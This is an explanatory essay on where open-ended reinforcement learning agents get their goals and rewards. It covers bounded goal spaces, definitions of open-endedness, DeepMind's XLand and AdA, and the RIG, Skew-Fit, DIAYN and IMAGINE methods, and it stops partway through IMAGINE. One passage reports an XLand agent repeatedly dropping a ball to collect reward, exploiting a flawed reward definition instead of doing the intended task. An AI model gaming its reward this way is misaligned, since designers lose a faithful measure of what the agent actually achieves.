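# Where open-ended learning agents get their tasks and rewards, and whether any space of goals can cover what humans pursue

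## The question, and the terms needed to ask it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game or a robot's workshop, and receives a number, the reward, after each action. Over many attempts, it learns to choose actions that bring more total reward. Researchers have used this method to train programs that play video games at a superhuman level, beat world-class players at chess and Go, and steer stratospheric balloons. In each case, a person decided beforehand what would earn reward.

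That arrangement works for a single job, but it is harder to see how it could work for open-ended learning, learning that keeps producing behaviour or goals an observer finds new, with no fixed end point. An agent meant to learn for life needs a steady supply of things to learn, each with its own measure of success. Somebody or something has to provide them, and it is doubtful whether any collection of goals fixed in advance could cover what people pursue.

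### Learning from a reward

An agent stands in one cell of a 10 by 10 grid. The *state* s is the cell it occupies, and an *action* a is a step up, down, left or right. A transition function gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s. In this grid every step succeeds, so the next state is certain. The *reward function* R(s, a, s′) gives a number for each step, say 1 for entering the top right corner, which ends the attempt, and 0 for anything else. The environment, the starting situation and the reward function together make up one *task*. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) point out in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* that the agent normally sees only the rewards it earns, never the function that produces them. A reward of this form is called a *Markov reward* because it depends only on the current step, not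 on anything the agent did earlier.

The agent's rule for choosing an action in each state is its *policy*. Learning means changing the policy so that total reward grows, and the total usually gives less weight to rewards that come late. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the rewards r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on add up to the *discounted return*:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The shortest route from the bottom left corner to the top right takes 18 moves. With γ = 0.9, the reward for taking it counts for 0.9¹⁷, or about 0.17. An agent that wanders and arrives on move 30 gets 0.9²⁹, or about 0.05. Both routes end in the same reward of 1, so the agent has a reason to learn the shorter one only because of the discounting.

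### From one reward function to many goals

An agent that can only walk to one corner is not much use. Training one agent for many goals is an old idea, which Colas and colleagues trace to work by Kaelbling in 1993, and the change to the mathematics is small. A set of reward functions replaces the single R, and the policy takes two inputs, the state and the current goal. The grid and the moves stay as they were. (Tasks can differ in any of their parts, including the environment. Goals within one environment differ only in what earns reward.)

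For the meaning of "goal", Colas and colleagues start from psychology, where Elliot and Fryer had described a goal as a mental representation of a future object that an organism commits itself to approaching or avoiding. They turn this into a pair:

g = (z_g, R_g)

Here z_g is a compact description of what the agent should achieve, and R_g, the goal-achievement function, is a reward function that measures progress towards it. In the grid, z_g could be the coordinates (7, 3), and R_g would return 1 when the agent stands on that cell and 0 otherwise.

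A goal needs both a description, z_g, and a reward function, R_g. Without z_g, the policy has no input that identifies the current goal, and without R_g, the agent has no reward to learn from. "Sort the objects by size" is a description, but someone still has to supply a function that inspects the objects and returns a reward. A description can be an entry in a numbered list of objectives, a target position or image (with a reward that depends on the distance to it), a condition that is either true or false, or a set of weights that mixes several objectives. The description and the reward function can also come from different sources, so it helps to ask where each one comes from.

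Once every description has a reward function, failed attempts become useful. Suppose the agent sets out for (7, 3) and ends up at (4, 4). It can learn from this attempt as a successful example of reaching (4, 4). Researchers call this hindsight learning, and it greatly reduces the amount of experience an agent needs.

### The argument about bounded spaces

Children keep learning new things for years without an engineer to set their targets. Sigaud, Caselles-Dupré and colleagues (2021) argued in *Towards Teachable Autonomous Agents* that reinforcement learning falls short of this, for reasons that build on one another.

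When an agent has a single reward function, that function fully determines what it learns to do, so its behaviour should converge to an optimum and then stop changing. For example, once an agent that must reach the corner of a grid takes a shortest route there from every cell, more practice won't change its behaviour.

Adding tasks only delays this point. Sigaud and colleagues argue that behaviour should again settle into a steady optimum as long as the set of tasks is bounded. If the grid agent has 100 goals of the form "reach cell x", one per cell, a complete policy needs a good move for each of the 10,000 combinations of current cell and target cell. No target is more than 18 moves away. An ordinary learning algorithm can fill in a table of that size, after which the agent reaches every goal by a shortest route and has nothing left to learn.

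One way out, proposed by Doncieux and colleagues in 2018, is to give an open-ended learner a potentially infinite sequence of unknown tasks. That removes the fixed end point, but it doesn't explain where the tasks and their reward functions come from. *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2023) later pointed out that if designers cannot anticipate the tasks, they cannot write the reward functions in advance either. According to the 2021 paper, every existing approach in practice returned to the bounded case: "first define a (bounded) space of reward functions, then sample from it". It is hard even to imagine a space that would cover all human activities.

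The grid illustrates that last difficulty. Someone could reasonably want the agent to visit every cell once, and a snaking route from a corner does it in 99 moves. The trained agent already has the skills it needs, since each move is just "reach the next cell". But the goal is not in the goal space. None of the 100 reward functions checks for it, and no function of the current cell could, because success depends on where the agent has been. A designer could add a record of visited cells to the state, the sort of remedy Colas and colleagues call ad hoc, but this would raise the number of possible states from 100 to as many as 6 × 10³¹. The designer could instead give the reward function a memory, but both remedies require the designer to think of the goal first.

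So the agent can exhaust a bounded space, and the space can also omit things worth doing. Making the space larger helps only with the first problem. A grid of a million cells keeps the agent busy for longer, and an endless grid might keep it busy forever, but neither contains any goals about the route.

How much the 2021 argument proves depends partly on what "bounded" means. It may mean that the number of goals is finite, or that the vocabulary is fixed in advance, however many goals can be built from it. From here on, a *bounded goal space* means one with a fixed vocabulary. XLand, a family of simulated games whose goals all combine statements from one fixed list, is an example. If the number of goals is finite, it is reasonable to expect the agent's learning to converge, provided the environment doesn't change and the agent doesn't forget. Convergence is less certain with a fixed vocabulary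 and infinitely many goals, because the agent might keep learning or might become good enough to achieve each new goal at the first attempt. Either kind of space could still leave some goals out.

Three questions follow, and an answer to one can leave the others untouched.

- Who supplies the tasks and their reward functions?
- Can any space of goals cover what humans do?
- Which tasks should an agent practise, and when, over a lifetime?

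A human tutor, for instance, could keep supplying tasks, but Sigaud and colleagues think that endlessly monitoring a learner and devising new tasks for it would be too much work. They propose agents that set their own goals and still let people influence the choice. A space that covers every goal gives no guidance on which ones to choose. If each of the grid's 100 cells can carry a reward of 0 or 1, there are 2¹⁰⁰ reward functions, about 10³⁰, and nearly all of them reward a scattered set of cells that no person would care about.

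### What counts as open-ended

Whether a system goes beyond the bounded case depends on what "open-ended" means. Sigaud and colleagues (2023) counted more than 200 machine-learning papers that used the term in 2022, very few of which tried to define it. They define it for a process that produces "tokens" over time, which may be goals, reward functions, policies or anything else. An observer considers the process open-ended if, for every time t, there is a later time t′ at which it generates a token that is new to that observer. Such a process must produce infinitely many distinct tokens, because at least one new token is always still to come. A learning problem is open-ended in this sense when its goals come from an open-ended process. The grid with 100 goals does not qualify for any observer, because it can supply at most 100 new goals.

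The observer is a person or an algorithm that judges novelty, and the definition sets no minimum standard for that judgement. Sigaud and colleagues acknowledge that this admits some odd cases. An agent told to count to N, for ever larger N, qualifies if the observer is naive enough. So does a robot told to travel at ever higher speeds that approach its maximum. One remedy is a stricter observer, who accepts only tokens that are substantially or interestingly new. The other is to require new goal *spaces* as well as new goals. One open-ended process would then generate the spaces, and another would generate goals within each. This comes closer to what the grid agent lacked, though a process could also keep generating trivial spaces. The definition also has a practical problem, because confirming that an agent satisfies it would require waiting forever.

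Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, give the observer more to do. Their observer watches a sequence of "artifacts" and learns to predict the ones to come. Write E[ℓ(t, T)] for the expected error in predicting the artifact at time T after seeing everything up to time t. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

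- **Novelty:** for every t and every T > t there is a T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. If the observer stops learning at time t, something harder to predict always lies further ahead.
- **Learnability:** whenever t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. Seeing more of the history always improves the prediction.

A television that shows random noise illustrates why both novelty and learnability are necessary. The observer soon learns that the picture is uniformly random, and after that the screen offers no novelty. If someone keeps switching to channels with arbitrary new kinds of noise, each switch may bring a surprise, but the earlier channels do not help to predict the next one, so learnability fails. The noise could still pass a looser test that required only something "new".

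Hughes and colleagues define what is interesting by the observer's choice of error measure, which the observer must fix without knowledge of the system. Open-endedness also depends on the observer's capacity. A stream of aircraft designs could be open-ended for an aerospace engineering student, but a mouse could not learn from it and a vastly more knowledgeable alien would find nothing new in it. They also allow for a finite time horizon, which makes the definition usable in practice. They estimate that AdA, an agent trained on a later version of XLand, was open-ended for about a month before novelty levelled off, partly because the task space was not rich enough. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) adopts the same two conditions and places existing systems, such as language models with added memory, on a continuum between static models and fully open-ended agents.

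Neither definition requires the agent to get better at anything. Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that an agent could produce novel, learnable behaviour forever without gaining information that improves its performance. They replace the observer with a measure of useful information. They use the bandit problem, in which the agent repeatedly picks one action from a set, with no states to pass through, and receives rewards that depend on unknown quantities θ. The "bit-equivalent" of a reward level is the least information about θ that an action must carry to achieve that reward on average. An environment is open-ended if some agent can keep the average bit-equivalent of its rewards growing in proportion to time.

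This is impossible with a finite set of actions, because picking one of n actions takes at most log n units of information. If the grid were a bandit with its 100 cells as the actions, the limit would be log 100, or about 4.6. Having infinitely many actions is not enough either. If their average rewards are independent draws from one distribution, the measure grows no faster than the logarithm of time.

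Zhu and Van Roy then construct a bandit that does qualify. It has infinitely many switches, each with an unknown value (−1 on average), and each action turns on a finite number of them. An agent that considers only the first M switches can gain only a limited amount of useful information, but one that considers more switches over time, on a suitable schedule, keeps gaining it indefinitely.

This bears on the 2021 argument in two ways. First, learning in the bandit need never end, even though the bandit has a single, fixed reward function. A fixed reward leads to steady behaviour only where the agent can reach an optimum, as it can in the grid. Second, the agent in the example still depends on a designer, who supplies a schedule of ever richer learning targets rather than tasks. Zhu and Van Roy count this dependence among the limitations of their work. It is still an open question how far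 the result carries over to environments with states, where most of the goals discussed above belong.

### What an agent must learn if nobody supplies its goals

An agent without a supplier has more to learn than how to reach goals. Colas and colleagues list four further things, each of which has a counterpart in the grid:

- **Goal descriptions.** The agent has to find a compact way of representing goals, such as a pair of coordinates.
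- **The set of valid goals.** It has to learn that (7, 3) is a possible target and (12, 3) is not.
- **Reward functions.** It has to work out what counts as having arrived.
- **The choice among goals.** It has to decide which cell to try next.

They call an agent *autotelic*, from the Greek for "self" and "end", if it generates its own goals and its own learning signals. In practice they apply the word to any agent that chooses among goals, even if an engineer has fixed the rest. At the start of each attempt, the agent observes its situation, draws a goal and acts on it. Afterwards it stores what happened, computes its own rewards and updates its policy. A more advanced agent also revises its goal descriptions, its reward functions and how it chooses goals.

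Choosing its own goals does not free an agent from a bounded goal space. A grid agent that draws its own target cells is autotelic in the weaker sense, but it still runs out of things to learn, as does an agent that is given its targets. When the survey appeared, only a few designs tackled all four problems. Colas and colleagues found that agents which learned their own goal descriptions did so inside a space that someone else had defined, such as camera images or positions on a plane. Such an agent could set itself a target image that no engineer had picked, but it could not set itself the goal "visit every cell once", because an image of the final position does not show the route.

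## XLand: a goal space built from a fixed list of predicates

The grid agent runs out of things to learn because it has only 100 goals. An obvious remedy is a space with far more goals than an agent can get through, and the AI company DeepMind built one in 2021. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes XLand, a simulated three-dimensional playground where a program generates games from a short vocabulary that engineers wrote by hand. The simulator computes every reward. XLand is therefore a good test of what size alone can do for a bounded goal space.

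### Worlds, games and co-players

A task in XLand combines a world, a game and a set of co-players.

The *world* is the starting state of the simulation. It consists of a walled landscape of floors and ramps, movable objects in three colours and four shapes (cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs), and up to three players. Each player carries either a freeze gadget, which holds an object still for five seconds, or a tagging gadget, which removes an object or another player for three seconds.

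The *game* gives each player a goal, and the *co-players* are the programs that control the other players. What the agent has to learn depends on all of these together. Suppose its goal is to hold a purple sphere or a yellow one. In an open field, it only has to walk to the nearer sphere. If walls hide both, it has to search and remember the way. If a co-player takes the purple sphere, the yellow one becomes the better choice. If the co-player tags everyone it sees, the agent may do best by staying out of sight.

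An episode lasts 900 steps, or two minutes of simulated play. The agent receives a small first-person picture, a few readings about its movement and what it is holding, and its own goal in coded form. It doesn't receive the other players' goals or its own reward, so while it plays it must judge from the picture whether it has succeeded.

### How a goal becomes a reward

The vocabulary consists of *predicates*, statements about the current state that are either true or false. Each one applies one of four relations to a pair of things:

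- **near(a, b):** a and b are at most one metre apart.
- **on(a, b):** a touches the top of floor b.
- **see(a, b):** b is in player a's field of view. If a is an object, nothing blocks the straight line between a and b.
- **hold(a, b):** player a is holding object b.

The things are the players ("me" and "opponent"), nine of the objects (slabs never appear in goals) and the coloured floors. Stooke and colleagues list 212 predicates, not counting duplicates such as near(a, b) and near(b, a). Of these, 54 use "near", 66 "on", 74 "see" and 18 "hold". A goal can also use the negation of any predicate.

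A goal is a set of options joined by "or", and each option is a set of predicates joined by "and". Write φᵢⱼ(s) for the j-th predicate in option i, with the value 1 if it is true in state s and 0 if it is false. The reward at each step is then

r(s) = maxᵢ [ minⱼ φᵢⱼ(s) ]

The minimum is 1 only if every predicate in the option is true, and the maximum is 1 if at least one option has a minimum of 1. For example, the goal might be "hold the purple sphere and be near the yellow pyramid, or see the opponent". An agent that holds the sphere far from the pyramid, with the opponent in view, gets min(1, 0) = 0 for the first option and 1 for the second, so its reward is max(0, 1) = 1. It receives this reward at every step while the goal is satisfied.

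This format, called disjunctive normal form, can express any condition that combines the predicates with "and", "or" and "not". XLand's goals are therefore limited only by the list of predicates and by basing the reward on the current state alone.

Hide and seek takes two very short goals, each written from the point of view of the player who has it:

- **Seeker:** see(me, opponent)
- **Hider:** not(see(opponent, me))

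At every step, exactly one of the two players earns a reward. If the seeker keeps the hider in view for 300 of the 900 steps, the seeker collects 300 and the hider 600, before discounting. The game resembles playground hide and seek but lacks two of its rules. In the playground, the seeker counts with eyes shut before setting off, and a hider who has been found stays found. Both rules depend on what happened earlier in the game.

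### A very large space can still be narrow

How many games does this vocabulary allow? Counting formulas would give too high a number, because different formulas can describe the same reward function. "See a purple sphere or don't see a purple sphere" is true in every state, and so is "hold a yellow cube or don't hold a yellow cube". Stooke and colleagues instead put bounds on the number of games that differ in their rewards. Let n be the number of players, n_o the number of options in a goal, n_c the number of predicates in an option and n_a the number of predicates to choose from, negations included. With C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things out of a, the bounds are:

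- **Lower:** (1/n!) × [ (1/n_o!) × ∏ᵢ C(n_a/2 − i·n_c, n_c) × 2^(n_c) ]ⁿ, with i running from 1 to n_o
- **Upper:** C(n_a, n_c)^(n·n_o)

The upper bound counts every way of filling the options, including duplicates. The lower bound counts only goals that never use a predicate twice. Any two such goals differ because one has an option that the other lacks. A state in which that option is true and every other predicate is false earns a reward under only one of the goals. This assumes that each predicate can be true or false independently of the others, which is only roughly true (a cube can't rest on all the floors at once).

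For two players with three options of three predicates each, and 200 predicates plus their negations, the formulas give about 10⁴⁰ and 10⁴². Stooke and colleagues quote a more cautious figure of over 10³⁷ games, made from over 10¹⁸ goals. Each game can take place in many worlds. A board of 9 by 9 tiles has more than 10¹⁶ layouts in which the ramps connect properly and players can move freely around at least half of the area.

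These enormous numbers measure only the *size* of the space, which is the number of different reward functions in it. Its *breadth* is the range of differences in the world that those functions can respond to. A very large space can still be narrow. For example, five independent predicates have 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations of true and false. A reward function assigns 0 or 1 to each combination, so there are 2³², or 4,294,967,296, reward functions. If two states agree on all five predicates, every one of these functions gives them the same reward, however it combines the predicates. Only a new predicate can distinguish such states. Adding a sixth predicate squares the number of reward functions but adds only one distinction.

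Some gaps of this kind are easy to fill. XLand's list has no near(me, opponent) predicate, so no goal directly rewards the agent for standing beside another player, but an engineer could add it. Stooke and colleagues note that the system is not tied to the current relations.

The goal "jump twice" would require more changes to XLand. Its players have no jump action. Even if they had one, and XLand had a predicate for being off the ground, the reward would depend only on whether the player is in the air now, so it could not count jumps. All rewards without memory have this limit.

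It isn't clear what predicate an engineer should add for the goal "build something beautiful". A player can pile up objects, but someone would have to write a test that inspects the pile and returns 1 if it is beautiful. The test for "near" uses a distance in metres, and beauty has no such measure.

### Choosing which games to practise

Most games chosen at random from the 10³⁷ available are too easy or too hard for a given agent to learn from. Random choice also rarely produces fully competitive games, in which the players are never rewarded at the same time, so the generator edits each game step by step until it has roughly the intended amount of competition.

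The training system then tests each proposed task before using it. It runs ten episodes with the agent and ten with a control policy that acts at random, and accepts the task only if all of the following hold:

1. **The agent has not mastered it.** High scores must be rare. A typical setting would reject a task if the agent scores above 450 out of 900 in any of the ten episodes.
2. **The agent can do something useful.** It must usually beat the control policy by some margin, for example by 2 points in all ten episodes. Otherwise the task is probably too hard to learn from.
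3. **Acting at random is not good enough.** The control policy's average score must stay below a threshold, such as 5.

As the agent improves, old tasks fail the first test and harder ones start to pass the second. The right thresholds also change over time, so Stooke and colleagues trained a population of agents, each with its own thresholds. The system periodically compared the agents on separate validation tasks. If one agent did at least as well as another on every measure and clearly better overall, the system replaced the weaker agent with a copy of the stronger one and slightly changed some of the copy's thresholds.

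Training also ran over five generations. Each new generation began by imitating the best agent of the previous one, which also joined the pool of co-players. In the first two generations, an agent that had achieved its goal earned its next reward for undoing it, then for achieving it again, and so on. This encouraged the agent to change its surroundings. The later generations trained on the ordinary reward.

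The tasks an agent trained on depended on its own performance, but a fixed rule, not the agent, selected them. The goals still came from the engineers' list of predicates.

### What the agents learned

The final agent had trained on about 700,000 games. Stooke and colleagues tested it on 11,746 tasks, made by combining each of 1,678 pairings of a world and a game with seven different co-players. None of the test games or worlds had appeared in training, even in a version with the objects' colours swapped.

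Raw scores on different games aren't comparable, because some goals take longer to reach than others. The researchers therefore divided each score by the best achievable score, as estimated from earlier agents. After two generations, the best agent earned some reward on 91% of the test tasks. Its median score was 79% of the estimated best, but its 10th percentile, the level it exceeded on nine tenths of the games, was only 23%. By the fifth generation, it earned some reward on 95% of tasks, with a median of 112% and a 10th percentile of 82%. The remaining failures were on tasks that a person couldn't have solved either, such as making an unwilling opponent pick something up.

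The agent did less well on 42 hand-designed tasks, many of them unlike anything in training. It scored on 36 of the 42. It failed, for instance, to lure a follower onto a particular floor or to herd another player towards a set of objects. It also failed a task that required building a ramp to cross a chasm. It fell in and got stuck, and the generator had never produced a pit without a way out.

When Stooke and colleagues removed only the filter that chose training tasks from a later generation, performance fell by about 65%. Early in training, after 16 billion steps, the full method earned some reward on 84% of tasks. Without both the filter and the self-play game of doing and undoing, the agent learned nothing useful.

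The agent's earlier training also helped it learn new tasks. On a selection of the hand-designed tasks, an agent trained from scratch for 100 million steps, about half an hour, reached 9% of the maximum possible reward. The general agent reached 39% with no extra training and 77% after the same amount of training. After this extra training, it could lead the follower onto the right floor. This is good evidence that practice on many games carries over to others in the same simulator, but XLand's own predicates still defined success in every one of these tasks.

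### AdA and rules that change from game to game

DeepMind's next version, XLand 2.0, moved the variety into "production rules", which can differ from game to game. Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) trained an agent called AdA in this environment in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*. Each rule pairs a condition with a list of new objects. When the condition becomes true, the objects in it vanish and the new ones appear. For example, bringing a yellow sphere near a black cube might replace both with a purple cube. The game can hide some or all of its rules from the player.

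In one test task the agent, AdA, has to hold a black cube, but there is none in the world. Bringing the right pair of objects together creates one, while the wrong pair disappears and leaves the task unsolvable. AdA gets several trials at each task. The world resets between trials but the agent's memory doesn't, so it can try combinations until one works, then repeat that one faster. Its neural network stays fixed during these trials. Researchers call the training that produces this ability meta-reinforcement learning, because the agent learns over many tasks how to pick up a new one.

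On 30 hand-designed tasks, AdA improved over repeated trials at about the same pace as human players, though the players complained of lag, which may have lowered their scores. People could solve a few tasks that AdA could not, including one that required using one object as a tool to move another, a situation that almost never came up in training.

XLand 2.0 can generate at least 10⁴⁰ tasks, but its goals are simpler than the original's. Bauer and colleagues dropped "and" and "or", so a goal is now a single predicate or its negation. They also removed the predicates about floors and added "touching". By a rough count, this leaves several hundred goals, down from over 10¹⁸. Nearly all of the variety in tasks comes from the rules, the worlds and the hidden information. As before, engineers write the relations, the rules use the same predicates as the goals, and the agent earns a reward exactly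 when its goal is true.

The rules fill one gap in the original space by letting designers set goals that depend on past events. Suppose that holding the purple cube turns it into a black cube, and holding the black cube turns it into a yellow pyramid. If the goal is to hold the pyramid, the agent has to hold the purple cube and then the black one, even though the reward function depends only on the current state. The black cube exists only if the agent has already completed the first step, so the current state reflects what the agent did earlier. Designers can use rules this way to require a sequence or a count of events, provided the list has a predicate for each event. The space still can't express goals about jumping or beauty.

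### Must learning in XLand come to an end?

According to the 2021 argument, an agent in a bounded goal space should eventually settle into a steady optimum. XLand's goal space is bounded both because its vocabulary is fixed and because 212 predicates can yield only a finite number of different reward functions, however long the formulas grow. Stooke and colleagues describe a process in which "the agent never stops learning", but they come close to conceding the 2021 argument when they say that the environment's expressivity and the agent's network limit this process.

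The experiments don't settle whether the prediction is right, because nobody trained an agent until it had mastered the whole space. An agent's progress can also slow before it reaches mastery. When Stooke and colleagues kept training the fourth generation, the fifth overtook it with the same amount of training, so there was still more to learn. Hughes and colleagues attributed AdA's levelling off partly to the task space. There is some evidence for this, since Bauer and colleagues found that low complexity in the training tasks can limit the gains from a larger network.

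Learning is also less likely to settle if the environment keeps changing, and in XLand the other players can change it. The best way to hide depends on how the opponent seeks, so if both players keep learning, each one's task keeps changing even though the reward functions stay the same. In XLand this happened only from one generation to the next, because the co-players had already finished learning.

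A defender of large spaces might reply that none of this matters in practice, because no real agent will reach the end of the list. The final agent's 700,000 games were fewer than one in 10³¹ of those available. An agent that had played one new game per second since the Big Bang would have played about 4 × 10¹⁷, still a tiny share.

This is true, but XLand's own results weaken it. The agent trained on a tiny fraction of the games and then earned some reward on every solvable game in the test set. If a modest number of skills (finding things, carrying them, watching the opponent) covers most of the 10³⁷ games, an agent could run short of new skills to learn long before it ran short of games. How soon that happens depends on how varied the games are, which their number doesn't measure.

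The reply also doesn't supply any of the missing goals. Sigaud and colleagues separately object to the word "open-ended" here. XLand and AdA provide a shifting supply of goals to learn from, which is easy to confuse with continual or lifelong learning, in which an agent keeps learning as its tasks change.

### Why engineers choose such spaces

One practical advantage of a hand-made list of predicates is that rewards take little computation, which is hard to achieve any other way. The simulator already tracks the position of every object, so checking whether two objects are within a metre takes only a little geometry. Each XLand agent trained on about 50,000 steps per second, far too many for a human to judge.

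The simulator also applies each reward definition exactly as written, but the definition may not match what the designer wanted. In one hand-designed task, the agent was supposed to stop a ball from rolling to the bottom of a slope, and it received reward whenever the ball was neither touching the bottom floor nor in its grip. The fourth-generation agent repeatedly lifted the ball and dropped it, collecting reward while the ball fell. The fifth-generation agent threw the ball up the slope and blocked it with its body.

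Another advantage is that designers can change a game gradually. Stooke and colleagues measure the distance between two games as the share of possible combinations of true and false predicates in which their rewards differ. They measure a game's difficulty as the share of combinations in which no player earns anything, and prove that two games never differ in difficulty by more than the distance between them. Suppose a lone player's goal changes from "A" to "A and B". The reward differs in one combination out of four, and the difficulty rises from 1/2 to 3/4, the largest increase that distance allows. A generator can therefore move from easy games to hard ones in small steps.

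That measure covers only the logic of a game. In one test, the agent had to place a purple cube near both a black cube and a yellow cube while keeping the black and yellow cubes apart. One in eight combinations of the three predicates earns a reward, but very few physical arrangements do, and the agent shuffled the cubes for most of a minute before it found one that did.

Writing every goal as a formula also makes progress easier to measure. A program can check that a test game differs from all the training games, and it can throw out games that no policy could win or lose. Researchers can then compare agents on the same thousands of tasks. If the goals were vaguer, it would be hard even to tell whether two of them were the same.

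These advantages attracted other researchers. *XLand-MiniGrid* (Nikulin and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the system of rules and goals as a free, flat grid world that runs at millions of steps per second, and supplied millions of ready-made tasks. Smaller groups could then run experiments like DeepMind's. The goals work much as they did in the original. *XLand-100B* (2024), which presents a large dataset of training runs in this grid world, explains that the rules can change the state, while the goals only check predefined conditions.

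## IMAGINE: new goals recombined from a partner's sentences

XLand's agents could pursue only the goals that engineers wrote into a list of predicates. An alternative is to let the agent build its goal space from what it has seen and done. If it also learns to tell whether it has succeeded, nobody has to write a reward function for each goal. Researchers built several agents of this kind from 2018 onwards. One of them, IMAGINE, could also put together goals that nobody had described to it.

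### Goals drawn from past camera images

A robot with a camera can take an image as its goal and try to make the scene look the same. Nair, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals*, had robots make up these images themselves. Their method, RIG, works in four steps:

1. The robot moves at random and stores what its camera sees.
2. A neural network called a variational autoencoder learns to compress each image into a short list of numbers, its code, and to rebuild the image from the code. Training also pushes the codes towards a bell curve, so that a code drawn at random usually stands for a plausible image.
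3. Before each attempt, the robot draws a random code z_g as its goal.
4. The reward in state s depends on the distance between z_g and e(s), the code of the current image:

r(s, z_g) = −‖e(s) − z_g‖

Comparing codes works better than comparing pixels, because two images of nearly the same arrangement can differ in a great many pixels.

RIG tends to repeat the same goals. If the robot rarely opens a door, nearly all its stored images show the door closed, so nearly all its goals do too. *Skew-Fit* (Pong, Dalal and colleagues, 2019) corrects this by giving rare images more weight each time the network trains. An image with estimated probability q gets weight q^α, where α is a negative number such as −1. Suppose 98 of 100 images show a closed door and 2 show an open one. With α = −1, the closed images have a total weight of 98 × 1/0.98 = 100 and the open ones 2 × 1/0.02 = 100, so about half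 of the next goals should show an open door.

The researchers tried this on a real door, without giving the robot any goals or rewards. With plain RIG, the robot began to open the door only after five hours. With Skew-Fit, it opened the door occasionally after three hours and nearly always after five and a half.

Some of these goals are also unreachable. *Contextual Imagined Goals for Self-Supervised Robotic Learning* (2019) points out that RIG treats every stored state as reachable at any time. If the room now contains three red cats, the agent cannot reproduce an image of a dog and two lions, however much it practices. *Physically-Grounded Goal Imagination* (2025) still lists this as a basic limitation and builds physics into the autoencoder to reduce it.

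### Skills that are easy to tell apart

An agent can also do without target images. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, gave simulated robots a set of skills that were only numbers to begin with. Their method, DIAYN, picks a number z at random for each episode. A second network, the discriminator, tries to guess z from the states that the robot visits, and the robot's reward is

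r = log q(z | s) − log p(z)

Here q(z | s) is the probability that the discriminator assigns to the correct number in state s, and p(z) is the probability of picking that number. With six skills, p(z) is 1/6. The reward is about 1.7 if the discriminator gives the correct number a probability of 90%, 0 if it does no better than chance, and about −2.8 if it gives the correct number only 1%. Each skill therefore gets the highest reward in states that the other skills avoid. DIAYN also encourages the robot to act as randomly as it can within each skill, which pushes the skills further apart.

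A simulated "half cheetah" learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, to do flips and to fall over. A four-legged "ant" learned to jump and to walk along many kinds of curve, though never in a straight line. Learning to run without a reward written for running is impressive, but falling over was not a skill anyone wanted. The skills are labelled only with numbers, so a user has to watch each one to find out what it does. With Skew-Fit, a user can instead show the robot an image of the desired result.

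### What the designer still fixes

*Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* sorts agents into three levels by whether the designer predefines both the goal descriptions and the reward function, only the reward function, or neither. The last column of this table adds what the designer still has to supply.

| What the agent learns | Example | Goal description | Source of the reward | What the designer still fixes |
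|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither part | XLand | Formula | Truth of the formula | The list of predicates |
| Descriptions only | RIG, Skew-Fit | Code of an image | Distance between codes | The distance rule and the use of images as goals |
| Both parts | DIAYN | Skill number | Learned discriminator | The number of skills and how often each gets practice |
| Both parts | IMAGINE | Sentence | Learned classifier | The partner and its vocabulary |

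The boundary between the first two levels and the third is not entirely sharp. RIG's distance rule is fixed, but it applies to learned codes, so what counts as "close" depends on the robot's experience.

Learning both parts doesn't remove the end point that the 2021 argument predicts. Eysenbach and colleagues show that in a grid world, the single best outcome for DIAYN is to divide the cells evenly among the skills. With ten skills and 100 cells, each skill would end up with ten cells, and the agent would have nothing left to improve. They fixed how often each skill gets practice partly because an earlier method that learned these frequencies soon practised only a handful of skills. Skew-Fit also has an end point. Pong and colleagues prove that under certain conditions its goals settle into an even spread over all possible states.

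These agents can also sample goals only within the "convex hull" of earlier ones, according to *Autotelic Agents*. This is the region inside a rubber band stretched around all the codes so far. The limit is approximate, because a bell curve also produces some codes outside the band. If a robot has only ever seen a puck on the left half of a table, it can aim for a spot between two familiar positions, but it is unlikely to propose the right half. If a push happens to send the puck there, the range grows. Skew-Fit makes good use of such accidents because it favours rare positions, but every new goal is still an image of a puck on a table.

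### A partner who describes what happened

Children set themselves goals they have never seen anyone reach, and language seems to help them do it. In *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration*, Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) built IMAGINE to copy this ability in a very simple form.

IMAGINE's agent moves around Playground, a flat square world, where it can grasp and release objects. Each scene contains three objects out of 32 types: ten animals, ten plants, ten pieces of furniture, water and food. Each object is red, blue or green. Animals grow if the agent brings them food or water, plants grow only with water, and furniture never grows. A small grammar produces 256 achievable goals, each starting with "go", "grasp" or "grow", such as "go bottom left" or "grasp any blue thing".

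The agent has a partner, a program that stands in for a parent. At the start of an episode, the agent announces its goal and the partner puts the necessary objects into the scene. At the end, the partner describes what the agent has achieved, for example "you grasp red door". The agent drops the "you" and keeps the rest as a possible goal. The partner never gives instructions or rewards.

The agent learns its reward function from these descriptions. It stores the final state of each episode as a success for every sentence the partner used and as a failure for every other sentence the agent knows. A neural network then learns to predict whether a sentence fits a state, and its output, 1 or 0, becomes the reward. Labeling the unused sentences as failures is safe only because the partner mentions everything it has a sentence for.

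Two design choices help the network handle sentences it was not trained on. It applies the same weights to each object separately and returns 1 if any object matches the sentence. It also receives the change in each object since the start of the episode. For goals with "grow", the trained network attends to the change in size, so it can recognise a growing tree even if all its examples of growth were animals.

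### From heard sentences to a new goal

IMAGINE makes new goals by swapping words. The agent looks for two known sentences that differ in only one word and treats the two words as interchangeable. It then tries the swap in other sentences.

- The partner has said "grasp red lion" and "grow red lion". The agent concludes that "grasp" and "grow" can replace each other.
- The partner has also said "grasp green tree". With the swap, this becomes "grow green tree", which the partner never says.
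- The agent applies the same swap to "grasp red lamp" and gets "grow red lamp", which is impossible in Playground.

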